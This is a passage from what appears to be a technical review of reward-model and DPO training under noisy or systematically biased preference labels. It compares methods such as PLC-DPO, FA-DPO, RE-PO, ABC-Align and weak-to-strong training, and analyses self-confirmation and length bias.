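Experiments on the smaller model suggest which parts of the method matter, though they added no random label flips. The full method averaged 59.0% over four benchmarks. Rescaling the margins alone gave 51.2%, which fits the earlier argument that rescaling alone corrects little. Giving doubtful labels less weight without reversing them gave 53.4%, and removing the flipped state gave 51.6%. Removing the tied state lowered the average only slightly, to 57.6%.

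The tied state also barely reflects real disagreement between raters. On a dataset with several raters per pair, its average share was 8.1% where raters were unanimous, 9.0% where they disagreed and 10.0% where most of them called a tie. It would therefore do little to protect a pair on which 60% of people prefer one answer as a matter of taste.

### Looking for self-confirmation

PLC-DPO derives its corrections from the model it is training, so it risks self-confirmation. Cho and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the method had identified the added flips by the end of training. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a larger flipped share than a randomly chosen unflipped pair, so 0.5 is chance. With 20% random flips, it was 0.731.

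The average flipped share was 0.473 on pairs with swapped labels and 0.197 on the rest. Since the rest outnumber the swapped pairs four to one, about 62% of the total flipped share came from pairs with unaltered labels. Some of those labels may have been wrong from the start. An independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of labels in a separate set of unaltered pairs, and the flipped share predicted those disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. The two models could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't establish that the labels were wrong.

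Early corrections had little influence. The first fifth of training accounted for 1.9% of the total correction weight. The mixing weight averaged 0.026 in that period, compared with 0.286 over the whole run. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.734 and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%.

These results make it unlikely that hasty early corrections cause most of the remaining errors. They provide less evidence about self-confirmation later in training, when the corrections are strong. The average could stay stable while the model recovers on some pairs and grows more confident in the wrong answer on others. To find out, researchers would have to track the correct labels that the method reverses and see whether the model later returns to them.

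A second test, in which Cho and colleagues made "hard-pair flips", went much worse. The AUROC was 0.293 when they flipped 5% of labels, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. A value below 0.5 means that flipped pairs tended to have smaller flipped shares than unflipped ones. At the 5% rate, "flipped" was the strongest state for 26% of all pairs. The paper doesn't explain why the two tests differ so much at 20%. If the hard pairs were difficult for the model to judge, its margins would have been a poor guide to which labels were wrong.

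### Keeping only confident predictions

A more cautious approach gives suspicious labels less weight but never reverses them. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026), a small neural network assigns each training pair a weight between 0 and 1, based on the margin between the two answers and the sum of their scores.

The theory behind it concerns ideal weights. If the true preference for an answer is 90% and random flips reduce it to 74%, labels for that answer need 3.2 times the weight of labels against it to restore the 90%. Qu and colleagues prove that a weighting trained against clean labels can find such ratios, given a large enough dataset and a flexible enough model. Their practical method replaces the clean labels with the model's own predictions:

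1. Take a trial training step using the current weights.
2. Predict the preferred answer in a sample of training pairs, ignoring the human labels, and keep only the predictions above a confidence threshold.
3. Translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, leaving the two answers alone.
4. Adjust the weighting network so that the trial step makes the model more likely to repeat its predictions on the translated prompts.
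5. Take the real training step on the human labels with the new weights.

The predictions in step 2 become hard targets, as in the T → 0 case, but they train only the weighting network. The language model still learns from reweighted human labels.

Qu and colleagues measured how the threshold trades coverage against accuracy, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's comparisons.

| Confidence threshold | Summaries: pairs kept | Summaries: accuracy | Anthropic: pairs kept | Anthropic: accuracy |
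|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 85.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| 60% | 70.9% | 82.7% | 56.3% | 75.6% |
| 70% | 45.2% | 88.1% | 27.7% | 83.6% |

These figures come from a model trained on unflipped labels, so accuracy could be much lower with label noise. A strict threshold also discards predictions that are mostly right. Subtracting one row from the next shows that predictions with 60–70% confidence were right 73% of the time on summaries and 68% on Anthropic's data. In the experiments with flipped labels, a threshold of 60% gave the best net result in five of six settings. Raising it to 70% made the predictions more accurate but usually made the final model worse.

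If a model makes the same prediction after the prompt is translated, that is only weak evidence that the prediction is right. At the 60% threshold on Anthropic's data, 24% of the predictions contradicted the original label, but translation changed the model's choice in only 3% of cases. So at least 21% of the predictions were wrong according to the original labels and stayed the same after translation. A model biased towards long answers would also pass this check easily, because the answers keep their lengths.

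GPT-5.1 compared the answers of Llama-2-7B trained with the method to those of standard DPO on 800 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the method won 73.8%, 76.3% and 74.8% of comparisons on summaries with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. On Anthropic's data, it won 72.4%, 80.4% and 62.0% at the same rates. It beat the best competing loss function by 8.4 points on Anthropic's data at 30% and by 4.2 points on summaries at 40%, but by less than 2.5 points in the other four settings.

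Qu and colleagues got much of the gain from a simpler rule, which replaced the network with a fixed weight equal to the model's predicted preference for the labelled winner. Its win rates were 72.1%, 76.5% and 68.3% on summaries, and 72.5%, 74.7% and 60.0% on Anthropic's data.

It is easy to work out what that simple rule does to a pair on its own. Let m be the share of raters who chose the first answer and p the model's prediction. Votes for the first answer have weight p and pull the margin up by 1 − p. Votes for the second have weight 1 − p and pull it down by p. The total pull is

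m · p(1 − p) − (1 − m) · p(1 − p) = (2m − 1) · p(1 − p)

Reweighting always favours the majority answer, however confident the model is in the other one, so it avoids the self-confirmation that a sharpened target can cause on an isolated pair. But it stops only when the prediction reaches certainty. If raters split 60 to 40 as a matter of taste, it pushes the prediction from 60% towards 100%, as repeated sharpening would.

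The learned weights distinguished flipped from unflipped labels, but less well as the flip rate increased. On summaries, at a 20% flip rate, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic's data at 40%, they were 0.52 and 0.50. The method still beat standard DPO there, so most of that gain must have come from something other than distinguishing flipped from unflipped labels, as with Luo and colleagues' reliability weighting.

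Qu and colleagues then trained the weighting network on a few hundred pairs whose labels three language models had checked. This version did better in some settings and worse in others, never by much more than three points. The checked pairs therefore helped little with random flips, though they might help more when raters share a bias.

### Letting a second model choose

Collaborative Reward Modeling, the method in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trains two reward models side by side. In each small batch, each model trains on the pairs that have the lowest loss under the other model. If one model has fitted a flipped label, its low loss on that pair can put the pair into the other model's next training step, but not into its own. At the start of each pass through the data, the method also sorts the pairs from large margins to small ones, so that both models train on the easy pairs first.

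Zhang and colleagues trained Llama3-3B reward models on Anthropic's data and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs for evaluating reward models. The method uses the ordinary human labels as targets and discards 20% of each batch when the added flip rate is 0% or 20%, and 30% when it is 40%. This makes it further from sharpening than PLC-DPO, but the experiments use actual reward models and include a direct comparison with self-selection.

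| Selection method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model filters by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| One model, easy pairs first, no filter | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models filter for each other, no ordering | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models, with ordering | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Self-selection scored higher than ordinary training but 6.4, 5.8 and 6.8 points lower than the full method. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute this gap to self-confirmation, but the gap is almost as large with no added flips as with 40%, so recovery from random flips can't account for most of it. Self-selection also did worse than sorting the pairs without removing any.

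Two collaborating reward models each outperformed an ensemble of two independently trained ones, scoring 76.4% and 77.6% compared with the ensemble's 68.8%. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained together reached 77.2%, compared with 73.0% for a single 7-billion-parameter model that needed slightly less computation.

The collaborating models were only modestly better than an ordinary reward model at identifying flipped labels. At a 40% flip rate, 83% of the pairs in their highest-loss 40% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. Discarding more pairs did not always help. At the same flip rate, discarding 40% of each batch instead of 30% lowered the RewardBench score from 74.4% to 69.8%, presumably because the extra pairs included many correct labels on difficult comparisons.

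### Where the gains appear and disappear

The next table gives the gain over ordinary training on the same labels, in percentage points. For the two DPO methods evaluated by win rate, it gives the win rate minus 50, with ties counted as half. These figures can't be compared with gains in accuracy, so the trend along each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Method and targets | Model and training data | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
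|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity correction: hard, reversed | Reward model, Llama-2-7B, Golden HH | Accuracy | – | −0.3 | +1.3 | +3.8 | +6.9 |
| Perplexity correction: hard, reversed | DPO, Llama-2-7B, Golden HH | Accuracy | – | +5.0 | +13.6 | +27.0 | +41.8 |
| Collaborative: human labels, filtered | Reward model, Llama3-3B, Anthropic | Held-out accuracy | +4.3 | – | +4.0 | – | +1.1 |
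| Collaborative: human labels, filtered | Reward model, Llama3-3B, Anthropic | RewardBench | +11.1 | – | +10.4 | – | +9.9 |
| Collaborative: human labels, filtered | Reward model, Llama3-3B, Skywork | RewardBench | +2.3 | – | +9.4 | – | +8.8 |
| PLC-DPO: close to sharpened, mixed with human labels | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B, Nectar | Win rate | 0.0 | – | +6.5 | +22.3 | – |
| Meta-reweighted DPO: human labels, reweighted | DPO, Llama-2-7B, summaries | Win rate | – | – | +23.8 | +26.3 | +24.8 |
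| Meta-reweighted DPO: human labels, reweighted | DPO, Llama-2-7B, Anthropic | Win rate | – | – | +22.4 | +30.4 | +12.0 |

None of these experiments trains a reward model on its own sharpened predictions. A direct test would flip a known share of labels, fit a reward model, sharpen its predictions at several temperatures and refit the model on them. It would also need a control refitted on unsharpened predictions, to separate the effect of sharpening from that of a second round of training. Two existing methods come close. Perplexity correction trains a reward model but takes its labels from a different model. PLC-DPO uses similar targets but trains a language model by DPO.

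At low flip rates, how much these methods help depends on the dataset. Perplexity correction slightly hurt a reward model that already ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, and PLC-DPO made no difference on Nectar without added flips. Collaborative training gained 2.3 points on the carefully curated Skywork data and 11.1 on Anthropic's data. The larger gain fits the estimate that many of Anthropic's labels are unreliable, though other changes in training could also produce it.

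Gains can also shrink at high flip rates. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, collaborative training gained 4.3 points with no added flips but only 1.1 at a 40% flip rate. On similar data, the reweighting method lost more than half its advantage as the flip rate rose from 30% to 40%. Das and colleagues' theory of retraining predicts this pattern, because a first model trained on too few reliable labels produces poor labels for retraining. Perplexity correction still produced gains at flip rates up to 40%, but it started with trusted labels and was tested on an easy dataset.

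All four methods limit the influence of early predictions. Perplexity correction starts from trusted pairs and gradually adds the rest. PLC-DPO waits to use its predictions until after a warm-up, and collaborative training begins with easy pairs. The reweighting method has a built-in warm-up because the trained model is identical to the original at the start of DPO, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

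The evidence on how long to wait is mixed. Collaborative training lost 2.1 to 2.6 points on RewardBench without its easy-to-hard ordering. When Cho and colleagues removed both the warm-up and the confidence-based mixing weight from the smaller PLC-DPO model, its average win rate fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, below ordinary DPO. But when they removed only the warm-up from the larger model, its win rate was 57.9%, against 58.3% with the default setting. A warm-up of 15% gave 64.4%, and one of 30% gave 59.1%. None of these runs had added flips. The confidence-based weight may therefore provide most of the protection, and it applies throughout training.

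## Experiments with biased or input-dependent errors

The errors in these experiments follow a pattern that a model could learn, unlike random flips. For example, a small model fails on questions that are hard for it, or a teacher consistently overvalues one feature.

### A strong model with a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the closest early test of sharpened targets against systematic errors. To study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels.

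The experiments measure the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

A student that learns to predict its supervisor perfectly will also reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the loss:

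loss = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, h)

CE is the cross-entropy, p is the student's prediction, w is the weak model's probability, and h is the student's own prediction hardened to 0 or 1. Using this loss is the same as training on the single target (1 − α)w + αh, which is the mixed target from earlier with λ = α and T → 0. Over the first fifth of training, α grows from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for hardening adapts so that half the predictions in each batch become 1, which keeps the student from assigning every example to the same class.

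Suppose the weak model assigns an answer a probability of 80%, α is 0.75 and the cut-off is 50%. A student that assigns the answer 55% gets a target of 95%, while one that assigns it 30% gets a target of 20% and so can keep disagreeing with the weak model throughout training. Without the confidence term, both students would have a target of 80%.

On 22 language classification tasks, the confidence term greatly improved results when the student was much larger than the supervisor. At the largest size difference, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slight harm when the two models were close in size. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, and the confidence term reduced the copying further.

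Reward modelling went much worse. Burns and colleagues used the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT, with a small reward model as the supervisor. Students trained in the ordinary way recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The confidence term did not fix this. Training the student first to predict the text of the comparison data, without preference labels, helped somewhat.

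The difference may come from what the student has learned before this training. A large language model can probably already tell whether a film review is positive, so a few rough labels are enough to identify the task. It may be less able to predict which of two decent answers a particular group of contractors would choose. Many preference pairs are also close calls, for which a hardened target is wrong whichever answer it favors.

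The "correct" labels in the reward-modelling task were human choices, so even a good result there would have been little evidence about shared rater bias. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may copy human errors more easily than these students copied a small model's errors, because pretraining text is full of human errors.

### Why a student copies some errors and not others

Later theory explains part of this. According to Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, the student's gain depends on its misfit to the weak labels. They take this from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), whose *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* deals with regression under squared error. Suppose the student picks the best fit to the weak labels from a convex set of functions, such as all the linear functions of its internal features, and this set includes the truth.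 Then

student's error ≤ weak model's error − distance between student and weak model

where the distance is the average squared difference between their predictions. If the weak model's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the weak model's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student improves by failing to imitate.

If a supervisor adds a bonus for length, a linear student with length among its features can express the bonus exactly. It then fits the weak labels perfectly, so both the distance and the gain are zero. If the supervisor's errors are scattered in ways that no linear function can follow, the student can't reproduce them, and it improves. Under the theorem, whether an error counts as bias or noise therefore depends on whether the student can express it.

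The confidence term is meant to keep the student from fitting its supervisor's errors when it could learn to imitate them. It helps only if the student disagrees with the supervisor on examples the supervisor labels wrongly early in training, before it has learned the supervisor's systematic errors.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) changes the training data instead of the loss. The researchers simulated unreliable supervisors with small language models and with people working under time pressure. These supervisors wrote example answers and compared answers. Fine-tuning on the examples still worked to some extent, but DPO on the comparisons did not improve the model further. The researchers then used the comparisons to decide which example answers to replace with model-written ones, and fine-tuned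 again on the revised examples. This beat DPO on mathematics, coding and safe instruction-following. The method does not train a reward model. If the supervisors who compare answers share a bias with those who wrote the examples, a biased example will usually survive the comparison.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a flip differ from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the corrected loss for random flips from earlier,

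loss = −ln[ (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) ]

where p is the predicted preference for the answer that the label favours. But the flip probability ε is now the output of a small logistic regression, which takes features of the pair as its input. The features are the answers' lengths, how probable the language model finds the answers, and the margin between them. Training alternates between the language model and the flip model.

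The gradient of this loss is the same as that of ordinary training with the target

σ( d + ln[(1 − ε)/ε] )

where d is the margin in favour of the labelled winner. This target is the probability that the label is right, given the model's own view and the flip probability. Sharpening multiplies the margin, whereas this formula adds a fixed amount to it. Suppose the model gives the labelled winner only 5%. Sharpening at T = 0.5 makes the target 0.3%. With ε = 10%, FA-DPO makes it 32%, so the label still pulls the model towards itself. At ε = 50% the target equals the prediction and the pair has no effect. Above 50%, the pair pushes the model away from its label.

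To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a second logistic model that computes a flip probability for every training pair. They reversed the labels of all pairs with a probability above 80%, and tuned the model so that this reversed a chosen share of the labels. FA-DPO's own flip model used only the lengths as input in these tests. The table gives the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on unaltered UltraFeedback test pairs.

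| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| *ROPO* | 70.8% | 64.9% | 58.9% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO did no worse with 40% of labels reversed than with 10%. The flips followed a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can correct every reversed label without losing information. The same result would be very surprising with random flips. The flip model learned the rule well, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.935 with the true flip probabilities. Those estimates rose mainly with the average length of the two answers, so the method could learn which answers were better from the shorter pairs and then detect that the labels on the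 longer pairs were consistently inconsistent with this.

The gain in answer quality was smaller on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels reversed, FA-DPO's answers beat the starting model's in 69.8% of comparisons, compared with 67.1% for label smoothing, even though label smoothing ranked test pairs barely better than chance. On Golden HH, the easy dataset from the previous section, these figures were 78.6% and 49.1%.

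### A flip model that cannot see length bias

FA-DPO uses two length features, the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between their lengths. Neither changes when the answers are swapped, which is deliberate because the order of answers in a dataset is arbitrary. But this also makes the estimated flip probability the same whether the label favours the longer answer or the shorter one. A rater who overvalues length errs only towards the longer answer, and these features can't represent that.

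Flip probabilities could still be useful when raters are biased. Suppose that when two answers differ greatly in length, raters always choose the longer one, and it is the better one half the time. The best flip probability for these pairs is 50%. FA-DPO would then ignore the pairs, which would stop the bias from spreading.

Training would not find this solution, though. With a flip probability of 50%, the loss on each of these pairs is ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the model predicts. A model that rewards length, with a flip probability of zero, predicts all of these labels and brings the loss close to zero. Minimising the loss therefore leads to a model that treats length as a merit, as expected from the earlier argument about two groups of raters.

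A second ambiguity is that the loss stays the same if every p is replaced with 1 − p and every ε with 1 − ε. A model that ranks all answers backwards and treats nearly all labels as flipped therefore fits the data as well as the sensible model does. Only the starting point determines which of the two training reaches. Xu and colleagues train on the labels for a while before relying on the flip model. On Golden HH with 20% of labels reversed, this warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

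Their theorems don't remove the ambiguity, because the proof that the loss leads to the right preferences assumes accurate flip probabilities, and the proof that training finds the right flip probabilities assumes accurate preferences. In practice neither is known at the start.

### Ratings that shift by one level

Some datasets record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trains reward models on seven-level ratings, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). The model learns cut-off points along with the scores, and a rating depends on which two cut-offs the difference between the answers' scores falls between. If raters say "much better" readily, the model can lower the top cut-off without changing any answer's score.

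The researchers tested this model with "systematic shift noise", which moves a rating by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. They say the learned cut-offs absorbed the shifts. Replacing labels with random ratings did more damage, although replacing a quarter of them made no difference.

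The "systematic" errors are a mild test of bias. A shift of one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into "slightly better", but it can't turn +1 into −1, so it never reverses which answer is preferred. If upward and downward shifts are equally common, they largely cancel out across similar pairs. If they all go the same way, they favour whichever answer comes first, and separate cut-offs for the two directions can correct for that.

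Length bias would move each rating towards the longer answer, upwards in some pairs and downwards in others. The cut-offs are the same for every pair, so they can't account for a shift that depends on the answers. The reward model could reproduce such a shift only by scoring longer answers higher, and training would push it to do so.

### Learning which raters to trust

If the dataset records who supplied each label, a method can try to estimate how reliable each rater is. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other, in this case the true preferences and the raters' reliabilities. Each round has two steps.

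1. **Expectation.** For every label, calculate the probability that it is correct:

w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

Here p is the model's predicted preference for the labelled winner, and η is the rater's reliability, the share of that rater's labels that are correct.

2. **Maximisation.** Train the model with w as the target for the labelled winner, and set each rater's reliability to the average w of that rater's labels.

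The first step gives the same target as FA-DPO's loss, but with one flip probability per rater instead of one per pair. In practice, Cao and colleagues update both the model and the reliabilities a little after every small batch.

They prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. When raters share a bias, this condition assumes that the model has already avoided it. An example shows what happens when the probabilities are wrong.

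Ten raters judge many pairs of answers. In half the pairs, the longer answer is more accurate, and every rater chooses it. In the other half, the shorter answer is more accurate, but seven raters are biased and choose the longer one. Every rater starts with a reliability of 90%, and the model starts by matching the vote shares. Suppose the model fits its targets perfectly in each round.

| Rounds completed | Model's preference for the longer, less accurate answer | Reliability of the seven biased raters | Reliability of the three careful raters |
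|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 98% | 90% |
| 4 | 82% | almost 100% | 80% |
| 6 | 91% | almost 100% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | almost 100% | 53% |

The procedure treats the careful raters as if they labelled at random, because they disagree with the majority on half the pairs. Each time their estimated reliability falls, their labels count for less in the next round, which moves the model further towards the majority. This is self-confirmation again, and using rater identities speeds it up. If seven raters had been careful and three biased, the same procedure would have corrected nearly all the errors.

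If the starting model had correctly preferred the shorter answers, the procedure would have reversed the outcome, giving the careful raters 100% and the biased ones 50%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. They start from instruction-tuned models with reasonable preferences and report that they never observed this failure.

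Their controlled experiment tests random noise. They treat GPT-4o's labels as the truth and create two artificial raters, one with the original labels and one with an increasing number of random errors. The estimated reliabilities closely follow the true ones for both raters. The raters share no bias, and the cleaner one's labels give the model a sound basis for estimating the other's reliability.

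They also trained on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. Most raters ended with a reliability close to 100%, but a minority ended well below that. Those in the minority may have been careless or may simply have had different tastes, and the histograms look the same in both cases.

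Much of the benefit seems to come from something other than estimating each rater's error rate. On a dataset without rater identities, where the method can only estimate one overall error rate, Mistral-7B gained 7.0 points, more than it gained on MultiPref. That gain also depended heavily on starting with a reliability of 90%. Starting at 99%, 75% or 55% reduced it to between 2.4 and 2.9 points.

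Individual examples are more encouraging. One prompt asks for the number of a topic category and nothing else. The labelled winner gives the right number, then invents further problems and gets several wrong. The labelled loser gives the same number and a short explanation. The method gave this label a 3.7% probability of being right. So the model could override a label that favoured a long, bad answer, presumably because most other labels had not trained it to score such answers highly.

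**Competence as a scale.** Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, also estimate scores and raters together by expectation–maximisation. They use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a rater's competence, c, multiplies the margin:

P(rater prefers the first answer) = σ(c · d)

A spammer who clicks at random has competence c = 0, and an adversary who prefers the worse answer has a negative c. A rater with a high c almost always picks the better answer, even when the margin is small. In this model, sharpening a prediction at T = 0.5 is equivalent to predicting how a rater with twice the competence would choose.

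Shejole and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges under certain conditions and report that it is robust to spammers and adversaries on real and synthetic data. Both kinds of bad rater are easy to describe on the model's single scale, but a rater who overvalues length is not, because multiplying a margin can't change how much accuracy counts relative to length.

In a table of margins with one row per rater and one column per pair, this model makes every row a multiple of every other row. If all raters share a bias, that is still true, and the bias becomes part of the scores. If only some raters have it, the rows differ in a second way that the model has no parameter for, and the scores will tend to follow the larger or more consistent group. Reversing the sign of every score and every competence also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so adversaries can be identified only by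 assuming that most raters are honest.

### Trusted labels against a biased teacher

*ABC-Align* addresses a different situation, in which a cheap teacher model labels thousands of pairs and people label only a few. But of these studies, its synthetic experiment is the closest match to shared rater bias, because the teacher's error is always in the same direction.

Frankel and colleagues give each answer 20 numerical features and define its true score as a weighted sum, w\* · x. The teacher scores answers with the weights w\* + μv, where v is a fixed unit vector and μ sets the strength of the bias. If v represented answer length, for example, μ would be the extra weight the teacher wrongly gives it. The teacher labels 5,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scores higher. Another 50 pairs have trusted labels, which come from the true scores with some noise.

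A linear reward model trained only on the teacher's labels can learn w\* + μv almost exactly. A model trained only on the trusted labels doesn't have the bias μv, but 50 noisy comparisons are very few for estimating 20 weights.

Their method combines three gradients in every training step: one from the human labels on trusted pairs (H), one from the teacher's labels on the same pairs (F), and one from the teacher's labels on the large pool (P). The step uses

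F + a(H − F) + b(P − F)

The difference H − F directly measures the teacher's bias, since both gradients come from the same pairs. The remaining bias is (1 − a) times the teacher's bias, whatever the value of b. Setting a = 1 removes the bias, but the step then has all the noise of a tiny trusted sample. Earlier methods of this kind, such as PP-SSL, keep a at 1.

With an unlimited supply of teacher labels, the best choice is

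a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the teacher's bias in the gradient, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the part of the variation in the human-label gradients that the teacher's labels don't predict. The table works this out for S = 1.

| Teacher's bias B | Best a, 50 trusted labels | Bias left over | Best a, 500 trusted labels | Bias left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.044 | 0.56 | 0.022 |
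| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.037 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

With 50 trusted labels, the method leaves more bias behind when the initial bias is 0.10 than when it is 0.50, because the smaller bias is barely distinguishable from noise in the trusted sample. Large biases are easy to measure, and the method removes most of them.

The true values of B and S are unknown in practice, so the method adjusts a and b during training, using estimates from the two halves of each trusted batch. Frankel and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 1 and averaged 25 runs at each value. Up to μ = 0.4, their method ranked new pairs almost as well as training on the teacher's labels alone, and better than training on the trusted labels alone. As μ grew, a rose and accuracy fell gradually. The method's advantage was greatest on pairs with similar true scores.

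How severe a bias of μ = 1 is depends on the length of w\*. Suppose w\* also has length 1, v is at right angles to it, and the features vary equally in all directions. The teacher then ranks 12% of pairs wrongly at μ = 0.4 and 25% at μ = 1. In the running example, raters gave 0.5 points for accuracy and 1.0 for length, so the bias was twice as strong as the preference for quality. That would correspond to μ = 2, which is outside the tested range.

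They then trained real reward models on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, updating only the final scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B. In the main comparison, the teacher's errors were random flips. With 1% of the human labels and a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time, the method reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for the human labels alone.

A second comparison used other models as teachers, along with 5% of the human labels. Frankel and colleagues say these teachers disagree with people mainly over style, such as verbosity and formatting.

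| Teacher | Agreement with human labels | Human labels only | Both pooled, no correction | PP-SSL | *ABC-Align* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The pooled labels did worse than the human labels alone when the teacher was poor enough, while the corrected versions never did. In the last row, the teacher agreed with people only half the time, so its labels carried no useful information, yet the method still gained five points over the human labels. The sampling error with 2,000 test pairs is only about one point, so something other than information from the teacher must explain that gain. It may be steadier training, and it could also explain part of the gains in the other rows. The second-best teacher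 also produced a better student than the best teacher did.

Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt on the related problem of evaluating models. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The method Frankel and colleagues use avoids this limit by allowing some bias, so its results may be slightly wrong.

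### What counts as a correct answer

As in the tests with random flips, most of these experiments take their test labels from the same kind of source as their training labels, so they would not detect a bias that both sets of labels share.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong reward modelling | A small reward model's mistakes | Human choices |
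| FA-DPO with added flips | A rule based on features of the pair | The dataset's original labels |
| *RE-PO*, controlled test | Random noise in one rater's labels | GPT-4o's choices |
| *ABC-Align*, real teachers | Another model's mistakes | Skywork's preference labels |
| *ABC-Align*, synthetic | A fixed bonus in the teacher's scores | A known scoring rule |

Only the synthetic experiment can show whether a reward model has learned quality or its raters' bias, but it uses the teacher's labels unchanged and does not retrain a model on its own sharpened predictions. The confidence term in weak-to-strong training does use such predictions, but in an experiment where human bias counts as correct.

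Combining the two designs would take little effort. A researcher could run the refitting test proposed for random flips on labels generated from a known score plus a bonus for length, with and without a few trusted labels, and increase the bonus until it outweighs quality. None of these studies includes that experiment.

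## Experiments in which models label their own training data

In the experiments described so far, almost every training pair had a label from outside the model, even if that label was wrong. When a model labels its own data, no outside label contradicts its mistakes, so self-confirmation should be easiest to see. Most studies of self-labelling aim to save money on human labels. They usually train on the answer the model rates most probable, which is the T → 0 limit of sharpening, and use filters or votes to keep bad labels out.

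### A reward model that starts from 15% of the labels

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, train an ordinary reward model on 15% of a dataset's labels and let it label the rest. A logistic function turns each answer's score into a probability that the answer is good. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Score both answers in every unlabelled pair.
2. Keep the pairs in which one answer's probability is above 55% and the other's is below 45%.
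3. If too few pairs pass (the minimum is about 600 for Anthropic's data), keep the pairs whose two probabilities differ by more than 30 points instead.
4. If too few pass that test either, stop.
5. Label the higher-scoring answer in each kept pair as the winner, add the pairs to the earlier training data and train again.

The first filter is loose. Probabilities of 55% and 45% correspond to scores of +0.2 and −0.2, so a margin of 0.4, or a predicted preference of 60%, is enough. The second filter requires a gap of 30 percentage points, which means a margin of at least 1.24, or a predicted preference of 78%. Huang and colleagues describe it as a way to bring in harder, more ambiguous pairs, but it admits pairs in which both answers look good or both look bad only if the model is fairly sure which is better.

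The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B reward models on held-out pairs.

| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summaries | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

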